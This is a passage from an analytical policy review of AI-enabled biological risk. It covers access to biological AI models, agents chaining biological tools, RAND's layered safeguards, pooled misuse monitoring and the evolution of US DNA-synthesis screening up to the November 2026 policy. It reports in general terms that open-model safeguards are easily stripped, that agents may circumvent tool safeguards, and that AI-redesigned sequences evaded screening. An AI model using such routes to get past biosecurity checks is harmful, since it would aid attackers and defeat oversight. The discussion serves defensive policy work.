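Cases like the Nairobi group's are one reason many scientists prefer open release. Anyone with suitable computers can use an open model without needing approval from a company in another country. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a report from the software platform GitHub that found rapid growth in contributors from Africa, Asia and Latin America and linked it indirectly to open AI tools. But running a large model takes expertise and expensive equipment, which a poorer laboratory may not have. Carter and Butchello argue that a free or cheap API could reach more people than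 a downloadable model.

Replication is harder to support through an API. Scientists may need the same model to check a result or build on it, but the company hosting the model can change or withdraw it. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’* describes how Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, announced a powerful model but did not release it, so scientists developing open tools had to guess how to match it. That model was proprietary rather than restricted for biosecurity, but withholding a model for safety could cause the same problem.

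Open models also help people who design vaccines or study weaknesses in existing defences. Restrictions could slow this work while a determined attacker found another tool. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes giving vetted defenders advanced models through trusted access. This may work well for the laboratories OpenAI selects, but it leaves a company to decide who counts as a defender.

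The main argument against open release is still that nobody can undo it. A government or developer can reverse an unnecessary restriction, though the research it delayed may be lost. Özcan and colleagues, writing about general-purpose models, add that licence terms against misuse are hard to enforce.

This is a good reason for extra caution with a few models, but without some threshold it would justify withholding nearly everything. Özcan and colleagues therefore want openness to depend on a risk assessment and evidence of safety. NTI would leave its lowest level fully open, and INHR had asked governments only to consider when regulating open models might be appropriate. Few people on either side want to close most biological models. The two sides disagree about where the threshold should be and whether developers or governments should set it.

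Restricting access to a model is most useful when it was trained on data that nobody else has. Carter and Butchello point out that if the code and data are public, a skilled group with enough computing power can train an equivalent model, so withholding the weights mainly makes misuse more expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controls on data could also make open release safer, because people couldn't get the data needed to restore a model's dangerous abilities. Supporters of open models might therefore have good reason to accept limits on a small amount of data.

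### Agents that use biological tools

NTI's risk levels apply to one tool at a time. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, published *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, which explains why this may not be enough. The paper deals with agents that choose and operate biological software for their users.

AI agents could partly replace the expertise needed to choose a biological tool, prepare its input and connect it to other tools. The Forum cites a June RAND assessment in which agents could already carry out initial tasks in selecting and operating several biological tools.

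One AI tool might propose changes to a protein, another might predict whether the new versions will be stable, and a third might plan experiments. Each might deserve a low rating because it does only part of the work and an expert has to connect it to the others. But an agent could run all three, use the results to improve the design and repeat the process many times, so the separate ratings would not reflect what the tools can do together. Under NTI's framework, anyone may use level 2 tools through an API, so an agent could reach several of them without anyone vetting its user. A few of Carter and Butchello's interviewees anticipated part of this problem and noted that basic user checks could help keep bots out.

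Agents could also weaken managed access. The Frontier Model Forum warns that they may increasingly be able to reproduce some functions of a restricted tool from published papers and open software. It cites experimental work by RAND suggesting that safeguards inside individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may get around them.

The Forum therefore wants evaluators to test agents and biological tools together, as INHR had recommended in December. Monitoring would have to follow an agent through a whole task, including the tools it uses and the code it runs, because each request might look harmless on its own. Riskier work might need extra authorisation and human review. The Forum also supports measures outside the models, such as DNA screening and controls on datasets, a combination similar to RAND's nine safeguards.

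The brief is preliminary and sets no thresholds. The Forum thinks some AI developers are well placed to test these combinations, but says they can't monitor biological tools in general. This is probably true, but it leaves nobody responsible for a combination of one company's agent and free software from several universities.

Organisations that run the whole system have an easier task. CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, is developing an agent-based system for pandemic preparedness and plans to use managed access as one of several layers of protection. Another could be a separate AI agent that oversees the system and flags risks. Sentinel Bio, CEPI's partner in the project, also paid for NTI's framework, so CEPI's choice of managed access is not entirely independent support for NTI's approach.

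## 2026: plans that combine several safeguards

Few of the people who proposed managed access expected it to work alone, but most advice before 2026 only listed safeguards. It told officials that governments should vet users, screen DNA orders and watch for outbreaks, but not which of these would stop a lone student and which might stop a hostile government. During 2026, RAND tried to turn the lists into a plan that matches safeguards to particular attackers and particular steps.

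### From a list to a plan

Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues drew up RAND's list in September 2025. They sorted possible measures into a framework and chose seven to develop first. In the journal version, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026), the seven include filters for biological design tools, rewards for people who report safety flaws, enforcement of existing protections for materials and equipment, and checks on a design's records before anyone makes the DNA.

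RAND and Helena held a workshop on 14 and 15 January 2026 with 22 participants, including AI researchers, biotechnology leaders, biosecurity experts, ethicists and systems thinkers. Small teams looked for safeguards at different points in the chain of risk, such as the abilities of AI models, weaknesses in infrastructure and supply chains, and gaps in governance. Attal-Juncqua and colleagues describe the result as a diverse set of technical, policy, operational and organisational measures, with preliminary roadmaps and a division of responsibilities among the organisations involved.

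The teams also identified trade-offs, dependencies and failure modes. A dependency is something that must exist before a measure can work. For example, a DNA company can check an order against a database of dangerous sequences only if somebody maintains the database. A failure mode is a way the measure could go wrong, such as a newly designed sequence not being in the database.

On 7 May RAND and Helena brought 15 specialists in biosecurity, health, AI, national security and foreign policy to Washington to turn the January measures into implementation plans. Attal-Juncqua and colleagues report that this meant identifying the resources each measure needed, the relevant organisations, the likely obstacles and a way to judge success. INHR's recommendations don't include a way to judge success.

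Neither workshop was an experiment, so the plans still rely on expert judgement. Four people who wrote up the January meeting, including Aurelia Attal-Juncqua and Steph Guerra, also wrote RAND's August strategy, so the workshops and the strategy are best treated as one line of work.

### How RAND built its strategy

RAND published *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* on 18 August 2026. The lead author, Guerra, has a doctorate in cancer research and previously built up the US government's capacity to test AI models for national security weaknesses.

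The strategy is for the worst cases, which the interviewer in RAND's podcast with Guerra (2026) describes as events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. Guerra puts confirmed COVID-19 deaths at about 7 million and deaths from the 1918 influenza at 50 to 100 million, so nature has already produced a pandemic of roughly that size. She worries that AI might help people acquire a weapon, get around biosecurity controls, or design an agent that doesn't exist in nature.

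The study first considered what different types of actor could do at each step towards a weapon, from the initial idea to weaponisation. It then examined how various safeguards would add friction at the main milestones, according to RAND's summary, reprinted in Homeland Security Newswire as *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. Friction means anything that makes a step slower, more expensive or more likely to attract attention.

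This method shows where a safeguard has no effect. Screening DNA orders seriously hinders someone who has to buy DNA, but it doesn't affect a state laboratory that makes its own. A plain list of recommended measures would include DNA screening without showing that difference.

Like RAND, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, matches existing recommendations to the steps of a deliberate attack. It also does this for an accident during legitimate research. RAND's strategy focuses on people who intend harm, so it is less useful to a laboratory director worried about mistakes.

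### The nine safeguards

RAND (2026) divides the nine safeguards into four groups.

| Purpose | Number | What the group includes | Whom it is most likely to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for open models, and managed access to sensitive systems | Individuals with little money or expertise |
| Screen products and customers | 1 | Wider checks on the biological materials needed for a weapon | People who must buy those materials |
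| Detect misuse | 2 | Real-time monitoring of AI use, and sharing of warning signs | People who spread their activity among several companies |
| Deter attacks | 3 | Early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response | States and well-funded groups |

The weakest part is probably the protection of open models. Steph Guerra's team tested several and found that they were comparable in ability to the leading models and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. In RAND's Q&A with Guerra (2026), she says that tamper-resistant safeguards would be ideal, but that it's unclear whether anyone will manage to build them. She adds that closed models are not tamper-proof either, and that getting information from a model is only one small step on a long path to an attack.

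Screening applies to that later part of the path, where an attacker needs physical materials. RAND wants to expand screening to cover more products and to include customers.

Detection deals with attackers who get past or around a barrier. Someone might question several AI models, approach more than one DNA company and buy supplies from separate vendors. Each company would see only a slightly odd customer, but the combined pattern might be alarming. RAND therefore wants companies, agencies and governments to share warning signs through common infrastructure that none of them could provide alone.

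The deterrence group includes measures that most people think of as public health. Attribution, or working out who caused an outbreak, makes an attacker more likely to face consequences. Early warning and rapid response make an attack less useful, since a government has little reason to release a virus if its enemy can contain the outbreak quickly. These measures would also limit the damage if deterrence failed.

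RAND accepts that some of the nine protections will take years to build and test. It argues for starting now because the protections will arrive too late if governments wait until the danger is undeniable.

### Individuals and states

A lone individual usually depends on other people's services. Such a person may need a company's chatbot for advice and a supplier for DNA, and may have no good alternative if either refuses. RAND thinks cutting off materials and information could be enough to stop someone in this position.

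A state can hire virologists, run its own laboratories and train or modify its own models. Guerra says that model safeguards alone wouldn't slow a sophisticated state programme, but that early detection and attribution might. A government has territory, an economy and leaders to lose, so it has to consider what would happen if others identified it as the attacker.

That reasoning is weaker for people who don't care about the consequences, such as a small group that wants to end civilisation and won't worry much about sanctions. Access controls matter more against such a group, as does outbreak response, which can save lives whatever the attacker's motive. Well-funded groups are harder to categorise because they can pay to get around some barriers but may have less to lose than a state.

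### If one country acts alone

RAND warns that several of the nine safeguards would be less effective if the United States acted alone. These are most likely to be the ones an attacker can avoid by using a foreign model or supplier. An American rule for open models wouldn't bind a foreign developer whose model anyone can download, and strict checks by American DNA companies would help less if a foreign company accepted the orders they refused. Managed access to a model would also help less if an equally capable one were available elsewhere.

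Information sharing would suffer too. If an attacker used a chatbot in one country and a supplier in another, neither government would see the whole pattern. Warning of an outbreak would come later if it started in a country with poor disease monitoring, and identifying who was responsible might require samples that only the affected country could provide.

Rapid response probably depends least on cooperation from other countries. A country that can develop and distribute vaccines quickly will protect its own people without that cooperation, although it would still benefit from early samples of the virus.

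### Do the layers add up?

A simple calculation seems to support defence in depth. Suppose three safeguards stop 50%, 60% and 70% of the attempts that reach them (these numbers are invented). Out of 100 attempts, 50 get past the first safeguard, 20 get past the second, and 6 get past the third. Together the safeguards stop 94% of attempts, although the best of them would stop only 70% on its own.

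This works only if the safeguards are independent, meaning that an attempt that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Suppose instead that 20 of every 100 attempts avoid all three. Those 20 get through, as do about 5 of the other 80, for a total of about 25. That is four times as many as before, although each safeguard works just as well on the attempts that reach it.

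| Invented case | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|
| Three independent safeguards | 6% |
| A fifth of attempts avoid all three | About 25% |
| A fifth avoid all three, and the best safeguard improves from 70% to 90% | About 22% |
| A fifth avoid all three, and a fourth safeguard stops half of the rest | About 22% |
| Only a tenth avoid all three | About 15% |

In this example, improving the best safeguard or adding a fourth hardly helps, because neither affects the attempts that bypass all the safeguards. Closing half of the routes around the safeguards helps much more. A government that judges its safety by the number of safeguards it has could therefore overestimate how safe it is.

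There are good reasons to doubt that real safeguards are independent. Chan and colleagues point out that insiders can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring all at once. AI may also cause safeguards that used to be separate to fail together. In one set of computer tests they describe, every AI agent beat the typical expert on tasks that included evading DNA screening. If a model's own safeguards fail, that model might then help someone get past the next barrier as well.

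Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. Someone with a 6% chance of getting through on each attempt has about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If investigators had a 20% chance of catching that person after each failure, the chance of success would fall to about 23%. This strongly supports RAND's emphasis on detection, because an attacker whose request is only refused can try again.

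Nobody has reliable figures to replace the invented ones. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that uncertain biological data and the role of laboratory skill make it hard to set baselines or to design safeguards that remain valid as AI improves. Several layers are probably safer than one, but any claim about how much protection nine layers give would be a guess.

RAND's combination has one advantage over three filters in a row, because outbreak response is less likely to fail for the same reason as the access controls. It works whether the attacker was an insider, a state or a student with an open model. Deterrence doesn't fit the calculation, because it reduces the number of attempts rather than the share that get through.

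### What pooled monitoring would cost

Companies already detect some suspicious behaviour on their own. According to War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Anthropic has reported five cases of people who hid which country they were in and sought Claude's help to enhance pathogens or toxins. A user blocked by one company can go to another, which may not know about the block. Companies would close that gap by sharing warnings about such users.

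It would also put information about many innocent people into one system. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system monitors a million users, ten of whom intend harm. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. Investigators would have to look into about 1,000 innocent people along with the nine, so fewer than 1% of the people flagged would be dangerous. Many of the innocent people would probably be biologists, because their ordinary work looks most like what the system is designed to detect.

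Combining sources could reduce these false alarms. The system might flag someone only after both a worrying conversation and an unusual DNA order. But matching the two means linking a person's chatbot account to their purchases, which is a greater intrusion than each company keeping its own records. A shared database would also be an attractive target for thieves, since it could contain unpublished research as well as personal details.

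RAND lists legal clarification among the investments its strategy requires. Governments would have to decide what a company may share, how long records may be kept, whether the police can see them without a warrant, and how a wrongly flagged scientist can clear her name. These choices matter at least as much as the detection software. A system that passes on only a few serious warnings would be much easier to justify than one that collects everyone's conversations in case they become useful.

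Axios objects that restricting publicly available data could also slow scientific progress. Drug companies already keep much of their data private, so new restrictions would mainly burden universities and research institutes that share theirs. Guerra replies that governments can fund large new datasets to help cure diseases and still limit the most dangerous data to legitimate scientists. She wants managed access instead of blanket bans, with a precise definition of a legitimate user, and cites existing controls on human genome data as a precedent.

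Guerra's reply is persuasive about access if approval is quick, but approval for human genome data often isn't. Her reply is less helpful on monitoring, because scientists who pass every check would still have their activity recorded. She also wants scientists to help develop the safeguards, which might at least produce rules they can accept.

### Doubts at Livermore

On 18 and 19 March 2026, the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory, held a workshop for people from policy, the military, universities and industry. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the discussion. The participants broadly shared RAND's view that different attackers call for different forms of deterrence, and that detection and attribution are central because a biological attack would probably be covert.

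The Livermore participants were much less worried about individuals. They reasoned that making a usable weapon would probably remain too difficult for individuals or small apocalyptic groups, since it must also be stored, transported and delivered. They thought larger terrorist groups might have the ability but would almost never have the intention, because these groups want dramatic attacks that people will immediately connect with them. The participants expected the threat of bioterrorism to remain fairly low, whereas RAND says AI is lowering the barriers that have kept biological attacks out of reach for most actors.

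The two positions conflict less than they seem to. RAND plans for an event that could kill tens of millions of people, so even a very small probability may justify the expense, while the Livermore group was discussing what is likely. But if the Livermore participants are right about individuals, spending on the access controls may do less good than spending on detection and response, which also help against natural outbreaks and attacks by states.

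Livermore also raised a difficulty for RAND's deterrence measures. Buchanan and colleagues write that nobody has a good explanation for why armies and terrorists have used biological weapons so rarely. Technical barriers seem low and deterrence seems weak, and the taboo may be stronger than people assume. Not knowing why attackers have held back makes it hard to predict how strongly better attribution would influence them. It might discourage a state that hopes to remain anonymous, but make these weapons slightly more attractive to a terrorist group that wants credit for an attack.

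Another problem is that RAND's plan depends on institutions that the United States has been cutting back. Buchanan and colleagues report that the government has stood down several biosecurity bodies, including the central coordinating function at the White House, and has withdrawn from the World Health Organization. They think the technology for a strong defence is now largely available but nobody has combined it into a working system. In their summary, they accept that some insecurity will remain, advise governments to manage the risks instead of trying to eliminate them, and recommend several strategies for different sectors rather than one.

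Others would give more weight to outbreak response from the start. The War on the Rocks article, whose author works on AI-assisted bioengineering and on how viruses jump between species, argues that defence should rest mainly on the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses, with a few additions specific to AI. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* makes resilience the basis of deterrence.

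### Asilomar and the question of who decides

Three weeks after Livermore, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which researches weapons of mass destruction, hosted a conference at Asilomar in California on 8 and 9 April. (This was separate from the anniversary conference at which researchers had supported controls on pathogen data.) More than 100 people attended, including staff of leading AI companies and US national laboratories, according to the center's *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026). They discussed both biological and nuclear weapons.

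The organisers concentrated on who should decide when a new ability is dangerous. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) observe that AI companies usually notice such an ability first, but that specialists in weapons and conflict are needed to judge whether it creates a real threat. The day before the conference, Anthropic announced that it was restricting its Claude Mythos Preview model because of its hacking abilities. Herzog and colleagues regard decisions like this as ad hoc and want a standing forum where developers and outside security experts jointly decide which abilities need closer scrutiny or limits.

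Such a forum could help people notice when AI moves an actor from one category to another, which RAND's grid of actors and steps can't do by itself. If a new model let a small group do what previously took a state laboratory, the safeguards assigned to small groups would no longer be enough. The idea for such a forum goes back to the expert meetings of 2023.

The conference launched an "Asilomar Process" to develop practical safeguards, and seven principles followed in June. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) state in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* that the conference secretariat, rather than the attendees, adopted the principles based on the discussions. Allison Berke, one of the five authors, also helped write RAND's 2025 list of seven measures, so the two projects are not entirely independent.

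## Screening of DNA orders, from voluntary guidance to federal policy

Almost every list of safeguards against AI-assisted biological attacks includes screening of DNA orders. Helena, NTI, INHR and RAND all recommended it, although their lists otherwise differ a good deal. Companies began screening voluntarily in the 2000s, before modern AI. In November 2026, the White House made screening a condition of federal research funding, with penalties for people who ignore it.

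### How a company checks an order

Customers usually order a gene by sending a DNA company its sequence as a text file. The company's software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Under the US government's 2024 framework, companies were to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) in an order, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). This helps the software detect a single worrying gene in a long, otherwise ordinary sequence.

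A match doesn't by itself make an order suspicious. Vaccine developers often need parts of dangerous viruses, and many pathogen genes don't contribute to disease. The 2024 framework let companies exempt a matching sequence if it posed no known risk, and they didn't then have to verify the customer.

For other matches, an employee finds out who the customer is, where they work and what they want the DNA for. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, calls this process straightforward in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The company then makes the DNA, delays the order while it asks more questions, or refuses the order. It keeps a record that investigators could use later, and may report the customer to the authorities.

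The human review is expensive. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, told KPBS (2019) that companies can automate most of the work, but that anything close to a match takes up a highly paid employee's time. She added that genes were getting cheaper to make while screening costs stayed roughly fixed. If screening averaged a hypothetical $5 an order, it would add 1% to the cost of a $500 order but 10% to that of a $50 one. As prices fall, a company that skips screening can therefore undercut its competitors by a larger percentage.

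### Resemblance and function

Most screening software flags a sequence if it closely resembles one in its database. This works well for known threats, but Gammack warns that it becomes less reliable when AI can redesign a sequence while keeping its dangerous function. *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that an October 2025 study in *Science* showed some AI-redesigned protein sequences could get past screening software in computer tests, and that screening companies issued fixes before the study was published.

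Screening by function would mean judging a sequence by what it does inside a cell or a body. A company might then stop an order for an unfamiliar sequence that probably encodes a working toxin, even though nothing similar is on any list. It might also approve a routine gene from a dangerous virus more quickly, because that gene plays no part in disease.

As with screening inside biodesign tools, the difficulty is predicting function from sequence, so two careful companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same order. A company can easily show an inspector that it checked a list, but it would struggle to prove that it judged a new protein correctly. A rule based on function therefore needs an agreed method that someone keeps up to date.

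### Voluntary guidance, 2002 to 2023

In 2002 scientists made poliovirus chemically, which showed that gene synthesis could be misused. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by government and private organisations. By the mid-2000s, private developers had written screening software that DNA companies could use voluntarily. In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended that the government issue guidelines for DNA orders, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI), a genomics research institute.

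*Double-Edged DNA*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues for voluntary guidelines and industry best practice rather than regulation, because regulations are slow to write and hard to change when technology moves quickly.

In 2009 leading DNA companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol, under which members would screen sequences and customers, keep records and follow guidelines for reporting problematic orders to the authorities. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* reports that the consortium updated the protocol in 2017. The article also quotes Max Ryadnov, a chemist at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, who thinks DNA companies understand the risks and want solutions but that governments are "very slow".

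In November 2009, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its own draft guidance for companies that supply synthetic double-stranded DNA and allowed 60 days for comments. It received 22 responses, according to the final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, published on 13 October 2010.

HHS issued its revision in 2023. The guidance now covers synthetic nucleic acids more generally and includes recommendations for customers, resellers and the makers of benchtop machines. It advises companies to verify each recipient of a sequence of concern, and everyone involved to record transfers of such material, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness. The revision came 13 years after the first version, so in this case voluntary guidance wasn't much quicker to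 change than regulation.

Companies could also ignore the voluntary guidance. Gammack calls the industry's arrangement "largely an honor system" and points out that a supplier that skips screening may win the order. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) notes that some companies in the United States and many elsewhere did not screen orders because they wanted to save money.

### Tying screening to research money

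As a remedy, Gronvall had suggested in 2019 that everyone with federal research funding be required to buy from companies that follow the guidelines, which would make screening a commercial advantage. President Biden's executive order on AI adopted this approach in October 2023. Agencies that fund life sciences were to make screening standards a condition of their grants, according to Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI*.

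The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released the details in April 2024 in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which presents the rules as a way to manage the risks of AI while keeping its benefits for biology. Researchers with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from suppliers who followed the framework.

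The framework gave suppliers a financial reason to screen, but to qualify they only had to declare that they complied. Buyers could look for the declaration on the supplier's website, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2025). Makers of benchtop machines had to make a similar declaration, report suspicious orders and protect their systems against hackers, according to the centre's *Manufacturers* (2024).

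President Trump rescinded Biden's AI order in January 2025. The purchasing requirement took effect on 26 April, and nine days later Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that gave OSTP 90 days to "revise or replace" the framework. The new order requires a "commonsense approach" that encourages comprehensive, scalable and verifiable screening, according to Rutgers' guidance to its researchers.

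### Fifteen months late

OSTP had received plenty of advice by the time the deadline for the replacement passed in early August 2025. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), which brings together researchers from universities, companies and government, supported the aim of verifiable screening and asked for regular updates to the standards in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025). Weathers (2025), in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, welcomed Trump's order because it would make the genetic material for deadly pathogens harder for bad actors to get.

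No replacement appeared that year or in the first half of the next. On 24 June 2026, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) released a letter to OSTP in which the senator noted that more than 400 days had passed since the order and that it was unclear whether a new framework existed. He asked for written answers by 17 July.

ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the framework as a condition of federal funding, but also carries a notice that agencies will revise or replace it. Suppliers were probably reluctant to spend money to meet rules that the government had promised to change.

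Those rules were also about to become stricter. On 13 October 2026, the framework was due to start judging sequences by what they do instead of what they resemble. OSTP had promised guidance on how to apply the new standard, but Ram (2026) reported on 2 October that it still hadn't appeared. Without it, companies would have had to decide for themselves which sequences were dangerous because of their function. The White House replaced the whole framework 23 days after the change was due.

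### The campaign for a law

During the delay, Congress began to consider a wider rule. On 29 January 2026, Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The bill would also give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, a "sandbox" for testing biosecurity tools. The government would have to review its existing biosecurity powers and begin to fill the gaps.

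S. 3741 would reach further than a funding condition because it would place the duty on suppliers rather than on researchers with federal grants. Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar support it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* also mentions a narrower House bill from the Republican August Pfluger and the Democrat Chrissy Houlahan.

An open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, followed late on 3 June. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, along with Nobel laureates and security experts from both parties, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI, 2026), a think tank that helped organise the letter. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) also lists former White House officials among the signatories. Signatories from the DNA industry include Gammack, several Twist Bioscience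 executives and the chair of the industry consortium.

Such a broad group of signatories is unusual in this field, but many of them would lose little from a screening law. ChinaTalk points out that the burden of screening falls mainly on DNA suppliers, so the heads of AI companies were asking for regulation of another industry. Most of the DNA makers who signed already screen orders, and a law would impose the same cost on competitors who don't. These interests help explain why companies agreed on this measure so much more easily than on limits to AI models, though they don't make the recommendation wrong.

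California considered a similar screening law of its own, Assembly Bill 1864. Gammack credits the state for acting but prefers a national rule, because he thinks differing state laws would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

### The policy of 5 November 2026

The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November, about 15 months after the deadline in Trump's order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy's main terms.

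| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same, including subrecipients |
| How a supplier qualifies | Declares that it complies | Obtains certification, using a screener that NIST has verified |
| What the supplier must screen | Each stretch of 200 nucleotides, with a stricter standard due in October 2026 | Every order of 50 or more nucleotides |
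| Benchtop machines | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |

In this policy, a screener is the system or service that checks the sequence. Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The policy calls suppliers that qualify "Adherent Suppliers". Benchtop machines may work offline to a limited extent, under conditions that NIST has verified.

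NIST has the largest job. It will write the standards for screening and verification, and maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It will also red-team screeners and suppliers, and set timelines and procedures for reporting. This should make two companies less likely to judge the same order differently. The list and algorithm will largely determine how far the new system judges sequences by function.

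The penalties are much heavier than before. The policy ties compliance to federal payments under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. NTI reports that a violation can lead to immediate loss of funding and a bar on new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to monitor what their laboratories buy.

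The requirements are phased in over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of reporting in *Science*. The last of them therefore takes effect in October 2027.

Suppose a university group with a federal grant wants the gene for a coronavirus surface protein in late 2027. It must buy from an Adherent Supplier, even if an uncertified company is cheaper. Screening may well flag the gene, in which case the supplier checks the group's identity and purpose before making it. The order may also go to the FBI, even though the group is doing routine vaccine research. NIST's reporting procedures will determine how often orders from honest scientists reach the FBI. A start-up with no federal money could order the same gene from any company willing to sell it.

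### Who escapes the rule

The policy's most serious weakness, which the start-up illustrates, is that it does not cover private laboratories, companies and individuals. NTI objects to this gap, as does Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in Wang, although he welcomes the policy and thinks it will make misuse harder.

Screening is most useful against people who must buy their materials, as RAND's strategy recognised. A lone attacker of this kind is unlikely to hold a federal grant, so the policy can hinder that person only if suppliers apply the same checks to everyone. The policy partly addresses this by stating that agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no method of enforcing this.

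Suppliers with both university and private customers may decide to screen everyone, since one system could be less trouble to run than two. Esvelt hopes they will. A company that sells only to private buyers has much less reason to screen, because certification would add costs without bringing in new business. According to NTI, the policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible companies have had to compete with those that skip safeguards.

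### Divided orders and old machines

Esvelt's other main objection is that the policy doesn't require screening below 50 nucleotides. He worries that someone could divide a purchase among several suppliers so that none of them recognises its purpose. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, share part of this concern. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, they call the policy a big step but say that technical advances have made screening gene-length orders insufficient on its own. They are supporting work on ways to screen shorter fragments.

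Better software could solve some of the problem. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have developed a tool that assesses the pieces in an order together instead of one at a time. On their test data, it caught every disguised sequence without flagging any harmless ones, according to Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp*, a Vietnamese news report. It may not perform as well on the variety of real orders. It also works only within a single order, so it could help with purchases from several companies only if suppliers shared information, which would bring back the privacy problems of pooled monitoring.

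The rule that benchtop machines must refuse unauthorised jobs applies to new equipment, but many laboratories already own older models. Wang reports that Gronvall told *Science* people could still misuse these. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but doesn't require them to. A laboratory with a working machine has little reason to give it up unless the offer is generous.

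Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop DNA synthesizers necessary for their goals, but as far as they can tell, nobody works full time on securing them. This is surprising because experts have worried about these machines since at least the first AIxBio meetings.

### Whether NIST can do the work

Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he told *Science* that NIST's funding is uncertain. NIST has much to do in little time, and NTI confirms that the policy makes the agency's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

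A delay at NIST could hold up suppliers and laboratories. Suppliers can't use a verified screener until NIST has verified one, and laboratories can't buy from certified suppliers until some have been certified. The government would then have to postpone the requirements or leave researchers with very few places to buy DNA. Some delay seems likely, since an earlier 90-day task took a year and a half.

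Esvelt expects the policy to add greatly to the workload of university biosafety officers, who already oversee laboratory safety. Since one purchase from a noncompliant company could endanger a whole university's grants, many institutions will probably check orders more strictly than the policy requires. That would make the policy more effective but could also slow harmless research.

The expense will continue after NIST publishes its first standards. As Hindustan Times notes, a screening system that passes a test today may not be safe a year later, so someone has to pay for updates and check that suppliers install them. The White House plans to review the policy at least every four years. This may be often enough for the rules on who must comply, but the list of sequences and the software will need review much sooner.

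### How much screening can do

Gronvall's broadest criticism is that the policy focuses on DNA made from scratch, although people can also obtain or alter genetic material in other ways. She considers screening necessary but only one of many measures, and would put more money into vaccines, hospital preparedness and other pandemic defences.

Sentinel Bio has reached a similar view of screening's limits but remains interested in screening. Monrad and colleagues describe a new programme on other points where suppliers could stop misuse, including contract laboratories, automated laboratories and sales of live pathogens. They also want better ways to pass warnings to the police.

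Under one proposed set of goals for 2030, more than 80% of DNA suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Legitimate customers should still get DNA cheaply and without much trouble, and a bad actor shouldn't be able to tell easily which suppliers might let an order through. That last goal is hard to reconcile with a system of approved suppliers, because honest buyers need to know which companies are approved, and bad actors could use the same information to find companies that aren't.

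Even if the industry met these targets, up to a fifth of suppliers might not screen fully. Monrad and colleagues, whose organisation has spent years promoting screening, accept that it could become less reliable than they once hoped and say they would then give it lower priority.

### What Congress has left to decide

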